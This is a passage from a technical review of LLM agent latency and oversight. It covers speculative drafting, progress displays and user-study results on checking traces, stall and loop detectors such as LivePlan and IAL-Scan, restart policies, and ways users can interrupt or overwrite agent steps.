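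They also tried a design close to Hua's, in which the target model writes its own drafts with reasoning switched off. On two planning benchmarks, these drafts were about as accurate as the small model's or better, but each took more than three times as long to produce. With Qwen3 as the target, the speedups were only 1.16x and 1.13x, compared with 1.51x and 1.37x when the small model drafted. This disadvantage nearly disappeared with Gemma, whose planning steps take longer, so the best draft agent depends on how slow the target is.

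After training on one planning benchmark, the small model matched the target agent's action on the other less than 30% of the time. An operator could keep training it on the target agent's latest actions, which Xu and colleagues found worked about as well as training it in advance. An agent that handles thousands of similar customer requests would therefore gain more than one that receives a new kind of request every day.

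Li and colleagues improved the draft model's predictions without training it by giving it a memory of earlier tasks and of its own mistakes. On simulated household tasks, its accuracy in predicting the agent's next observation rose from 16% to 40%. They tested the method on recordings of finished runs, so their time savings are estimates.

### Reviewing a draft instead of repeating it

In the design by Hua and colleagues, the target agent writes out every step itself, even when the draft is right. They suggested that the target agent could instead judge several proposed steps together, and Wang and colleagues built a system that does this. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, does the routine work and runs read-only actions immediately. It stops before taking an action that would change something, such as a customer's order. A model about 100 times larger then reads the steps so far, keeps those that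 make sense and replaces the first bad one.

This saves time because a model reads much faster than it writes. The looser standard also lets the system keep valid steps that differ from what the large model would have done. When Wang and colleagues made the reviewer accept only the exact step it would have taken, success on retail tasks fell from 87.7% to 82.5%.

On airline tasks, the average time fell from 305 seconds to 126, and the success rate stayed at 86%. On retail tasks, the time fell from 162 seconds to 88, and the success rate from 88.6% to 87.7%. The loss was larger on a harder set of long business tasks, where the time fell from 307 seconds to 175 but the success rate dropped from 15.2% to 10.5%. A reviewer can reject a bad step, but the weaker model still does much of the work.

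The speed gain disappeared when the small model ran on a single local graphics card and the large one ran in the cloud. The small model was then no faster than the large one, and for two of the three cloud models tested, tasks took longer with both models than with the large one alone.

The system in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026) checks even less. It looks for familiar sequences of actions, such as logging in and then fetching a list. If the large model confirms the first action, the system may accept the remaining actions without checking them. On AppWorld, a test involving everyday apps, the average time fell from 356 seconds to 196, and the agent completed 68 of 168 tasks instead of 70.

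Most of that gain came from ordinary speculation, though. A version that confirmed every step took 212 seconds and still completed 70 tasks. Skipping checks saved only another 16 seconds. Both versions used three graphics processors, while the ordinary agent used one.

### When the tool is the slow part

Speculative planning shortens the time an agent spends deciding, so it helps little when the wait comes from a slow website or a long software test. When Xu and colleagues added 5 seconds to every tool call, the speed-up on τ²-bench fell from 1.58× to 1.20×, and on another benchmark it nearly disappeared.

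Some systems start slow tools early, while the model is still reasoning. This made Yu and colleagues' coding agent 1.31 times as fast on 100 software repair tasks and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. The gain depends on how much of the running time the tools take up. *ETA* (2026) reports that tools took up only 4.1% of the time in one agent that reasons at length, so running them entirely during the reasoning would make that agent just 1.04 times as fast.

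While a tool runs, the agent in *IdleSpec* (2026) drafts one plan for a useful result and another for an empty or irrelevant one. For the Norfolk trip, it could work out what to do if the flight search found nothing under budget.

Predicting an agent's actions far ahead remains difficult. In *AOSpec*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a model exactly predicted a coding agent's next action 20.9% of the time, but got five in a row right only 1.2% of the time. They also found that 17% of tool calls took up 97% of tool time. Their system tries to predict those few slow calls without predicting every action in between, and runs them early in isolated copies. In replays of recorded runs, it cut total time by 12% to 33%, with the largest savings for the fastest models.

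All these methods work best on steps another model can predict, so a user with an unusual request may still wait the full time for the steps that make it unusual. On those steps, the user may know something that neither agent does, such as which of two airports is closer to the hotel.

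## Showing progress and the time each step takes

Users need to see which step the agents have reached and which earlier steps are settled in order to contribute what they know. With a single agent, the interface can list each action as it happens. Such a list becomes confusing when a draft agent runs ahead of a target agent, because steps finish out of order and some depend on a draft that the program will discard.

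### Putting parallel work in order

Hua and colleagues handled this with a rescheduling mechanism, which holds back finished outputs and releases them by two rules:

- A draft step appears only after the target agent has confirmed every earlier step or replaced it with its own.
- A target step appears only after all earlier target steps have appeared.

The program enforces both rules with two counters. One holds the number of the last draft step on the screen, and the other holds the number of the next target step due. While the draft counter is lower, the program waits for the next draft, shows it and raises the draft counter by one. When the counters are equal, it waits for the target agent's version of that step, shows it and raises the target counter. The user therefore always sees draft 1, target 1, draft 2, target 2 and so on. (The published pseudocode gives no starting values. The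 draft counter has to start one below the target counter, or the display would skip the first draft.)

Suppose the Norfolk trip takes four steps: an outbound flight search, a return flight search, a hotel search and a check of the total cost. The draft agent takes 2 seconds per step but gets the return date wrong. The target agent takes 12 seconds for the first step and 8 for each of the others, and the actions take no time. The table shows when each output finishes and what appears on the screen under the two rules. If the program printed everything immediately, each output would appear when it finished.

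| Time | Output that finishes | What the rescheduled display adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Draft 1 | Draft 1 |
| 4 s | Draft 2 (wrong date) | – |
| 6 s | Draft 3, built on the wrong date | – |
| 8 s | Draft 4, built on the wrong date | – |
| 10 s | Target 2, which replaces draft 2 | – |
| 12 s | Target 1 and a new draft 3 | Target 1, draft 2, target 2, new draft 3 |
| 14 s | New draft 4 | – |
| 18 s | Target 3 | Target 3, new draft 4 |
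| 20 s | Target 4 | Target 4 |

If the program printed output immediately, the user would read a hotel search and a cost check that it was about to discard, and would see the target agent's second answer before its first. The rescheduled display never shows those two discarded drafts.

It also shows the user when the plan is waiting for the target agent. After draft 1 appears, nothing changes for 10 seconds while the target agent finishes the first step. Hua and colleagues wanted users to see the target agent's computing time for each step, but the gap between a draft and its confirmation only partly shows this, because it measures how long the step delays the display. The target agent spends 8 seconds on step 4, for example, but the user sees a gap of 2 seconds because most of that work happens while step 3 is still on the screen.

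A slow tool causes a pause in a different place. If the hotel site took 30 seconds to respond, the target agent would first confirm the hotel search, then pause before the next draft. A user who understood the system could use this to tell a slow model from a slow website, but couldn't tell from either pause whether the answer would ever arrive. Hua and colleagues tested the design only with simulated users, who lost patience after a set number of seconds, so it is unknown whether real people would interpret the pauses correctly.

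### What current agents display

Anthropic's *Agent view* documents a screen for keeping track of several Claude Code sessions at once. The screen gives each background session one row and groups the rows by whether the session needs input, is working or has finished. Each row shows the session's current activity and its age. The age is counted from the start of the session, so it doesn't show how long a step has been frozen. A second timer, such as "waiting 3m", appears only when the agent is waiting for the user.

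The text in a working row comes from the agent's recent output and changes at most once every 15 seconds. During a long turn, a small model also rewrites it every few minutes. The row therefore reflects what the agent has written about its work and can lag behind what the agent is doing.

Plan checklists have become less common in Claude Code. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Interactive mode* described a task list that the agent created for complex work, with each task marked as pending, in progress or complete. According to Anthropic's current documentation, only older models, up to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, fill in the list by default. With newer models, it stays empty unless the user turns it on.

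OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes how Codex explains its plan before making a change and keeps a transcript of its actions. *Codex CLI TUI Shortcuts and Slash Commands* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a command that shows how many tokens the session has used and another that shows recent output from background commands. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* calls a thread "running" when Codex is actively working on it, so the label would also apply to an agent repeating the same failed search.

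Browser agents can show pictures as well as text. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes the display of Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft. One side of the screen lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other side shows the live browser and screenshots taken at regular intervals. Clicking an action brings up the matching screenshot. The paper also reports that displays across a wider range of agents, including Google's Deep Research, use planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries and citations.

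For users who are working on something else, Claude Code sends a notification when a background session finishes, fails or needs input. Codex has alerts for finished turns and approval requests. A diagram in *The Codex CLI Notification Pipeline* (Vaughan, 2026) shows only the finished-turn alert reaching the external hook that can post to a service such as Slack. Someone relying on Slack could therefore miss that the agent had stopped to ask permission.

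Each of these signals can point to a stall, but each also has an innocent explanation:

| Signal | Possible sign of a stall | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A step runs far longer than similar steps did | A slow website or a long software test looks the same |
| Current action | The same action stays on screen or keeps coming back | The agent may be working through many similar files or pages |
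| Token count | The count rises but no new results appear | Useful reasoning also raises it, and it can stand still while a tool hangs |
| Plan checklist | No item changes for a long time | One item may cover most of the work, and the agent marks its own items |
| Reasoning summary | The summary returns to the same obstacle | Hard problems need several attempts, and a summary can leave out the repetition |
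| Live view or screenshots | The page stops changing | The agent may be reasoning about what it has just read |
| Completion alert | No alert arrives | An agent that is working normally doesn't send one either |

Movement on the screen is especially weak evidence of progress. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists a fix for a spinner that kept turning after the program had reconnected to a tool server. It also lists a fix for the routine that condenses long conversations, which could fail and retry indefinitely until Anthropic limited it to three attempts.

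A display is more useful when it identifies what is holding up the work. According to claude.nagdy.me's *Advanced features*, an unofficial guide, Claude Code's spinner turns red when the automatic safety check on an action stalls, so the user doesn't mistake the delay for a slow tool. Claude Code can also show a panel of file changes that refreshes whenever the agent edits a file or runs a command. If the trace grows for a long time while this panel stays the same, the agent may be stuck or just reading.

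The main display can also look normal while a background command is frozen. When a command exceeds its time limit, Claude Code usually moves it to the background instead of stopping it, and in a local session it can then run with no time limit. The user has to open a separate list to see it.

Users can also ask the agent what it is doing. Claude Code answers side questions while the main work continues, using the conversation so far but not the reply it is still writing. It can't use tools to answer them, so it could explain which software test it started and why, but it couldn't check whether the test had frozen.

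### How well people find errors in a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting a website's tuna appetiser recipes into a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could edit the agent's plan, watch its browser or take over. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

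The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Nine of the 12 participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long or repetitive. Eight wanted to do other work while the agent ran, largely because it was slow, but had trouble catching up when they returned. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

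For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter versions of the trace. Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. Citation was a written explanation of the answer, with phrases that linked to the supporting screenshots. Specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, such as a train search being set to Friday, and then the assumptions the agent had made. For each design, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right, and they could still open the full trace.

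| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s | 2.08 |

The percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, and each design had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier questions. The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can visit the right pages in a sensible order and still misread one of them. Specification avoided some of these mistakes, but participants using it went back to the full trace more often (eight times, against four for Flowchart and two for Citation), and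 some felt lost without the order of events. The original Magentic-UI display came last in overall preference, at 3.00, but the eight people who also ranked the designs for checking an answer put it first because of its detail.

The third study tested a combined design on 12 new participants. The design kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Each participant judged eight answers, four with this design and four with the ordinary trace, and had about five minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, which is now an old model.

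The effect sizes in the table are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Combined design | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
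| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The new display helped participants reach a verdict sooner and raised the number of correct judgements from 35 to 37 out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design, and that the two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting right answers.

They were also more confident when they missed one. This is the only effect in the table whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and it barely does (0.01 to 1.88). The interval for speed includes zero, so the apparent gain could be chance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A real product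 would have to generate these marks automatically, which could add more errors.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays, since some said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Detail against legibility

These studies measured whether people found wrong answers, mostly in finished runs, and none measured whether they noticed a stall. Some stalls may be easier to find than wrong answers, since a person can recognise ten identical searches without knowing the right answer. But participants struggled mainly with long, repetitive traces, and this problem is likely to be worse when an agent is stuck. A full trace of the 786-step run that Yuan and colleagues recorded would contain plenty of signs of trouble, but few users would read it.

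Shortening the trace can remove that evidence. By default, Claude Code collapses some tool calls into a single line such as "Called slack 3 times", and the user has to open the detailed transcript to see more. The line is easier to read and its count may suggest repetition, but it doesn't show whether the agent made three useful calls or repeated the same one. Summaries written by a model can have the same problem, because "still looking for flights" would be accurate whether the agent was checking another airline or repeating an identical search.

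Participants in the second study wanted an overview with details they could open. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which lists of completed actions tend to leave out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest showing a list of requirements on the screen and updating it as the agent works. For the Norfolk trip, "return flight within budget: not found after 12 searches" would give the user a reason to look more closely, and a link to those searches would show whether the agent had tried different options or kept repeating the same one.

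Such a display should also list the agent's assumptions. Participants praised this, and Sidecar shows assumptions in a similar way. Claude Code has a related feature in which a second agent periodically rereads the conversation and points out one thing the user may have missed, such as a trade-off the main agent never mentioned. The feature is off by default, and each check uses extra tokens. The second agent has no tools either, so if the trace lists three items in a cart that holds two, it can't open the cart to check.

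## Telling a stalled agent from a slow one

The simplest way to judge whether an agent has stalled is to time its current step and compare that with how long similar steps usually take. Software can also check whether the agent is repeating actions, and it can respond without waiting for the user.

### What elapsed time reveals

If every flight search took between 20 and 40 seconds, with each duration equally likely, the user could take a longer wait as a sign that the search was closer to finishing. They would expect to wait 30 seconds at the start, but only 5 more once 30 had passed.

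Agents often take many short steps and a few very long ones. Suppose 90% of steps last 10 seconds on average, the other 10% last 300, and the durations of each kind follow an exponential distribution. Within each kind, a running step's chance of finishing in the next second is then the same however long it has run. A step of the short kind therefore always has an average of 10 seconds left, and one of the long kind always has 300.

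At the start, the expected wait is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 300 = 39 seconds. Most short steps soon finish, so a step that is still running is increasingly likely to be a long one. After *t* seconds, the chance that it is long is

*P* = 0.1*e*^(−*t*/300) / (0.9*e*^(−*t*/10) + 0.1*e*^(−*t*/300)),

and the expected remaining time is 10 + 290*P* seconds.

| Time waited | Chance that the step is long | Expected remaining time |
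|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10% | 39 s |
| 10 s | 23% | 76 s |
| 20 s | 43% | 136 s |
| 30 s | 67% | 204 s |
| 60 s | 97% | 292 s |

After half a minute without a result, the user should expect to wait five times as long as at the start.

### When to stop waiting

The time already spent is lost whatever the user does, so only the time ahead matters. Let *R* be the expected remaining time if the user waits to the end, and *C* the time the alternative takes, such as looking up the flight by hand. Interrupting is better than waiting to the end when *R* is greater than *C*. If the alternative takes two minutes, *R* exceeds *C* after about 18 seconds.

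The rule prevents interruptions that come too early, but it doesn't identify the best moment to interrupt. At 18 seconds, interrupting and waiting for the step to finish take the same time on average, but the user can also wait a little longer and decide again. The step has about a 6% chance of finishing within the next second, so waiting that second saves an average of 7 seconds of work by hand. Waiting remains worthwhile until that chance falls to about 1 in 120, which happens after 53 seconds. A user who gives up at that point spends an average of 24 seconds per step, compared with 39 for someone who always waits.

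A stalled step may never finish. If even a few steps never do, the expected remaining time is infinite from the start, so comparing it with *C* is useless, but the chance of finishing in the next second is still a useful guide. If the long steps in the example never finished, the user should give up after about 46 seconds instead of 53. When the alternative takes only two minutes, it hardly matters whether a silent step is slow or stalled.

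Whether a long step is slow or stalled matters when the alternative to waiting takes a long time. If doing the step by hand would take 20 minutes, the user should always wait for a slow step, because it has at most 5 minutes left on average. But if the long steps never finish, the user should give up after about 70 seconds.

### Starting again

The program can also cancel a step and try it again. Suppose it cancels any step that reaches 30 seconds and needs 5 seconds to start a new attempt. In the example, the average time per step falls from 39 seconds to about 14, because a step that was long on one attempt will probably be short on the next. This works only if the delay comes from that particular attempt, as with a dropped connection. A software test that always takes five minutes would never finish, because the program would cancel every attempt at 30 seconds.

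In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied when to restart programs whose running time varies by chance. If you know the distribution of running times, the best plan is to restart after the same cutoff each time. If you don't, you can let successive attempts run for 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 units of time, and so on. On average, this takes longer than the best plan by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the best plan's running time.

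That guarantee assumes unlimited time, but agents usually have a budget. Jain and Vedam (2026) prove in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* that no fixed cutoff is best for every task under a budget. Restarting helps when attempts either finish quickly or never finish, but it prevents any success when every attempt would finish just after the cutoff. An agent that has produced no result looks the same in both cases, so a program needs other evidence to decide correctly whether to restart it.

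Even an accurate alarm can lower an agent's success rate. Suppose half of an agent's runs would succeed, and a monitor with 90% accuracy raises an alarm on 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. If the program restarts the run after every alarm and no restart succeeds, the success rate falls by 5 percentage points. If 80% of restarts succeed, it rises by 35 points. Jain and Vedam give the same range for a monitor with 90% accuracy.

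They also tested restarts with a coding agent on 19 software issues. With one model, restarting after 16 of the 30 allowed calls seemed to raise the success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. With another model, restarting lowered the success rate by 42.29 points. They then compared restarting with continuing at several points in the runs, but they didn't have enough data in any of the 103 comparisons to say with confidence which was better.

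Even a strong model has difficulty timing a restart. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares restart policies on 47 recorded runs. Restarting every run at step 10 threw away runs that would have succeeded, and restarting at step 50 left too little of the budget for another attempt. When GPT-5.5 decided when to restart, it chose step 39 on average, which was also late.

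### Limits, counters and rules

A limit on time or steps is the simplest automatic detector. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop*, the main toolkits for building agents, including LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, offer one. A limit requires no judgement about what the agent is doing, so it also ends long runs that are going well.

Counting repeated actions can catch a stall earlier. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a program that runs coding agents for up to 300 steps per task. After five identical tool calls in a row, the program sends the agent a reminder that "you already have this result" or, if the calls failed, an instruction to try something different. After eight identical failing calls, it ends the run. The detector was on in every experiment, so its effect and rate of false alarms are unknown.

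Two tool calls count as identical only if the tool's name and every character of the input match. An agent can therefore read a long file in sections without setting off the alarm, but it could also avoid the alarm by changing one word in a useless search. An agent that checked five times in a row whether a long build had finished would get a reminder it didn't need.

LivePlan, a monitor for coding agents, uses broader rules. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, describe how it checks each action before the agent carries it out. It keeps two records of the run:

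- a graph of the agent's thoughts and actions, in which a return to an earlier point indicates repetition and a repeated cycle indicates a loop;
- a list of phases, such as exploring the code, reproducing the bug, editing and testing, which shows when the agent skips a phase or stays in one too long.

LivePlan treats more than seven steps in one phase as stagnation. Liu and colleagues based this threshold on ordinary runs, in which the longest phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent solved the task and 7.61 when it didn't. These averages are close, so the rule is likely to flag many healthy runs.

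When LivePlan detects a loop or a skipped phase, it blocks the action, up to five times in a row. When it detects stagnation, it lets the action go ahead but adds advice, because a long search through the code may be necessary. The advice can be a standard message or come from a second, usually stronger model.

On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, LivePlan called in the second model in 83–94% of runs. With MiniMax-M2.5, the figure was 83%, although the ordinary agent solved 52.5% of the tasks. So on at least a third of the tasks, LivePlan called in the second model even though the ordinary agent had solved the task alone.

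These frequent alarms did little harm. Across three models, LivePlan solved 92 tasks that the ordinary agent failed, but failed 11 that the ordinary agent solved. When the second model reviewed the run every five steps, with no rules to detect trouble, the agent gained 99 tasks and lost 44. Some of these changes are due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

Rules like these are fast and use almost no compute. But as *Cadence* (2026) points out, agents have different sets of actions, so developers have to adjust LivePlan's rules by hand for each new agent.

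They also can't detect a bad plan that the agent carries out in an orderly way. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore pauses a coding agent once, without waiting for an alarm, just before the agent first edits the project's code. Another model then writes a repair plan. By then, the agent has usually completed more than half of its actions and gathered evidence for the plan. Compared with LivePlan, at similar spending on the second model, this improved the success rate by 3.2% on one benchmark and 3.7% on another.

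### A trained monitor

Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing, can get stuck without repeating the exact same action. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, describe an agent that had to add an item to a shopping cart. When a menu opened by accident, the agent tried to close it by pressing Escape and then clicking elsewhere on the page. These actions brought it no nearer to adding the item, but a counter of identical actions would not flag them.

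Wei and colleagues trained a language model to recognise steps where an agent is stuck. They collected 300 runs and had GPT-5.2 label the steps in each run five times. A step counted as stuck if GPT-5.2 marked it as stuck in at least three of the five rounds, and as not stuck if it never did. They discarded steps marked once or twice. The model reads the agent's reasoning and actions for the current step and up to five earlier ones. With 149 million parameters, it is small enough to run after every step.

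On steps not used in training, the monitor matched GPT-5.2's labels 93.9% of the time. It caught 92% of the stuck steps, and 91% of its alarms were correct. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because discarding the ambiguous steps made the test easier. The labels also reflect GPT-5.2's judgment, so they don't show whether the agent would have recovered on its own.

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how often agents get stuck. The published figures imply that about 36% of the test steps were stuck and that the monitor raised a false alarm on about 5% of the others. If only 5% of an agent's steps were stuck, about half of the same monitor's alarms would be false.

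### Finding endless loops before an agent runs

Developers can find some loops before anyone uses the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop*, a study from July 2026, presents IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for "infinite agentic loops" in an agent's source code. It works in four stages:

1. It reads the code and lists the model calls, tool calls, loops, limits and changes to stored data.
2. It connects them in a graph. This includes connections that the code doesn't state directly, such as a toolkit sending a tool's result back to the model.
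3. It looks for cycles in the graph that the agent can reach and that keep calling a model or tool, or keep adding to the stored data.
4. It checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle. GPT-5.5 then helps to filter out harmless cases.

An exit that depends on the model, such as stopping once it requests no more tools, doesn't count as a limit, because it may never happen. Limiting one agent to ten turns also isn't enough if a second agent can restart it any number of times, because the pair can still run forever.

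The researchers scanned 6,549 Python agent projects with IAL-Scan, which reported 74 loops. Manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms had limits that were hard to find in the code. In one confirmed case, an NVIDIA virtual assistant responds to an empty answer by asking the model for "a real output" and calling it again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

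The confirmed loops affect only 0.7% of the projects, but the true figure may be higher. The researchers found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed when they checked what two other methods had flagged, and there may be others that no method found. The study identifies loops that could run forever, not ones that users had encountered. It also leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons the code doesn't reveal, such as an agent that uses all 300 of its permitted steps on useless hotel searches.

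### What to do after an alarm

The best response depends on how reliable the alarm is and how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary reminder adds a few lines of text, while stopping an agent that is making progress may waste an hour's work. Fan and colleagues' program sends a reminder first and stops the run only if the agent keeps failing.

Standard reminders raised success rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points in Liu and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Pro. Letting a second model write advice for the particular problem raised them by 5 to 15 points.

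The program can also hand over to a stronger model, as Wei and colleagues' system does when its monitor detects a stuck step. On OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, a small model succeeded 43.3% of the time alone and 58.2% with help from Kimi K2.5, a larger model. Kimi K2.5 alone succeeded 60.1% of the time but cost 13 cents per task, compared with 5 cents for the two models together. A second monitor, which determined when the larger model checked the work, also contributed to the combined system's result.

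A restart lets the same model try again without its earlier mistakes in the context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this mathematically. If a clean attempt has a 76% chance of success and an attempt made after a failure in the same conversation has an 11% chance, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 99% with clean attempts and 81% in one conversation. The calculation treats clean attempts as independent, which is too optimistic for a task the model can't do.

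A clean restart also discards useful work. The system in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) starts a new conversation but gives the agent access to the code edits from the abandoned run, which it can keep or ignore. This worked better than starting with nothing. The system doesn't pass on a written summary because summaries tied the new run to the old run's faulty reasoning.

If the agent lacks information that only the user has, the program should ask for it. *ZORO* (2026) describes a panel that alerts the user when a coding agent gets stuck or skips a step. The user can then pause the agent, redirect it or tell it to reread its instructions.

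### What detectors miss

A long exploration can look like a stall. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, LivePlan intervened at step 14 because the agent had spent a long time reading code. The advice was correct, but the agent followed only part of it, later undid one of the right changes and failed. Without that intervention, the ordinary agent kept reading until step 24 and then solved the task.

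The repetition counter, LivePlan and the trained monitor can't detect a hung tool, because they examine steps as the agent produces them, and the agent produces none while it waits. Only a time limit will end the wait, but it can't distinguish a frozen program from a long calculation. Separate limits for each tool would help, since 30 seconds may be long for a flight search but short for a set of software tests.

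Looser rules catch more loops with small variations, but they also flag useful work. An agent that searches for flights on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday may be comparing prices, or it may be repeating a search that can't succeed because the airport code is wrong. The actions look much the same in both cases, so a detector also has to check whether the results contain anything new.

The trained monitor can do this only if the agent describes the results correctly, because the monitor reads the agent's text and never sees the screen. In the shopping example, the agent wrote that the menu was still open. If it had wrongly written that the menu had closed, the monitor would have had less reason to raise an alarm.

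## Stopping, replacing and redirecting a step

A detector can flag a stuck flight search but can't supply the flight number from the user's old email. In Hua and colleagues' system, the user can supply a whole step, either by cancelling the target agent's call while it is still running or by overwriting the answer just after it appears.

### Cancelling a slow step

The user first sees the draft agent's step and then waits for the target agent's version. If the wait gets too long, the user presses a key, and the program does the following:

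1. It cancels the target agent's call for that step.
2. It asks the user to type the step.
3. It records the entry as if the target agent had produced it, without checking whether it is right.
4. It lets all other calls continue.

The fourth point works only if the entry matches the draft. The calls for later steps start from the draft, so if the user types something different, the program has to cancel them and restart both agents from the new step. It does the same when the target agent rejects a draft.

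In the earlier four-step example, the draft agent takes 2 seconds per step and the target agent takes 8. The plan takes 14 seconds if every draft is right and 20 if only the first is wrong. Suppose the user interrupts the first step at 5 seconds, 3 seconds before the target agent would have answered.

| First draft | What the user does | Plan finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Waits | 20 s |
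| Wrong | Enters the right step instantly | 17 s |
| Wrong | Spends 4 seconds typing the right step | 21 s |
| Right | Waits | 14 s |
| Right | Enters the same step, instantly or after 4 seconds | 14 s |
| Right | Enters a different step instantly | 17 s |
| Right | Spends 4 seconds typing a different step | 21 s |

If the user's entry differs from the draft, the three remaining steps take another 12 seconds, so the user has only 3 seconds to type before interrupting becomes slower than waiting. If the first draft was right, interrupting saves no time, because the call for the fourth step runs until the 14-second mark anyway.

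Three seconds is very short for some of these tasks. An action in TravelPlanner looks like "FlightSearch[Cincinnati, Norfolk, 2023-03-12]", which has 45 characters. Someone typing 40 words a minute would need about 13 seconds to enter it, and the plan would take about 30 seconds, nearly as long as the 32 seconds the target agent takes on its own. OpenAGI's actions are easier to type because they are tool names, such as "Image Denoising". But the program requires an exact match, so a user who typed "Denoise image" would trigger a needless restart.

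Interrupting helps much more when one call is far slower than the others. If the target agent needed 60 seconds for the first step, the plan would take 60 seconds with a correct first draft and 72 with a wrong one. A user who interrupted at 20 seconds and took 4 seconds to type the right step would cut these times to 24 and 36 seconds.

Cancelling the call before the user types can also slow the plan down. In the example with a wrong draft and 4 seconds of typing, the target agent would have answered while the user was still typing. If the program kept the call running until the user pressed Enter, it could use whichever answer came first, and the plan would take 20 seconds instead of 21. A key for accepting the draft would also help, since a user who agrees with it currently has to retype it.

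### Overwriting a finished step

The second interruption is for a step the user doesn't want. When the target agent's answer appears, the user has a short time to replace it with another step, which the program again treats as correct.

If the target agent confirms a correct first draft at 8 seconds and the user instantly overwrites it, the agents have to redo the other three steps, and the plan takes 20 seconds instead of 14. Avoiding a 6 a.m. flight is worth the extra six seconds, but the user has to react in time. Once the program has fully presented a step, the user can't change it, and the system can't return to an earlier one, so a traveller who notices the departure time only when the hotel appears can't change the flight.

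Hua and colleagues recognise that this forces users to watch closely, which Pu and colleagues' participants often failed to do. The user must also supply a complete step, because the system can't act on a suggestion such as "find something later in the day". Hua and colleagues left suggestions and backtracking for future work.

### Tests with simulated users

Hua and colleagues studied interruptions by simulating a ten-step plan in which the target agent took 8 seconds per step and half of the drafts were right. A simulated user interrupted between 0 and 10 times, each time 1 to 5 seconds after a draft appeared. They ran the simulation five times for each number of interruptions. The more often the user interrupted, the less time each step took on average.

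The settings make this result almost inevitable. If a draft takes 2 seconds, as in another of the paper's simulations, the user's step arrives 3 to 7 seconds after the agents start on that step, always before the target agent's answer. The simulated user also makes no mistakes, and the description includes no time for typing.

In a second analysis, Hua and colleagues used waiting times from the OpenAGI experiments to count how often a user might lose patience. They tried patience limits of 5 to 10 seconds for the two faster pairings, with ReAct and chain of thought, and 11 to 21 seconds for the pairing with debate. The difference between speculative and ordinary planning was clearer for less patient users. Speculation had reduced the average time per step from 8.7 to 5.9 seconds with ReAct, from 8.0 to 5.5 with chain of thought and from 34.8 to 21.5 with debate.

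This analysis counts moments when someone might want to interrupt, but it doesn't measure whether interrupting would help. Real people also don't have a fixed waiting limit, and the same person may accept a long wait for a hotel search but not for a simple sum. Neither simulation included a wrong entry. If a user typed the wrong return date, the target agent wouldn't check it, and both agents would look for a hotel on the wrong nights.

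### Sending a message during a turn

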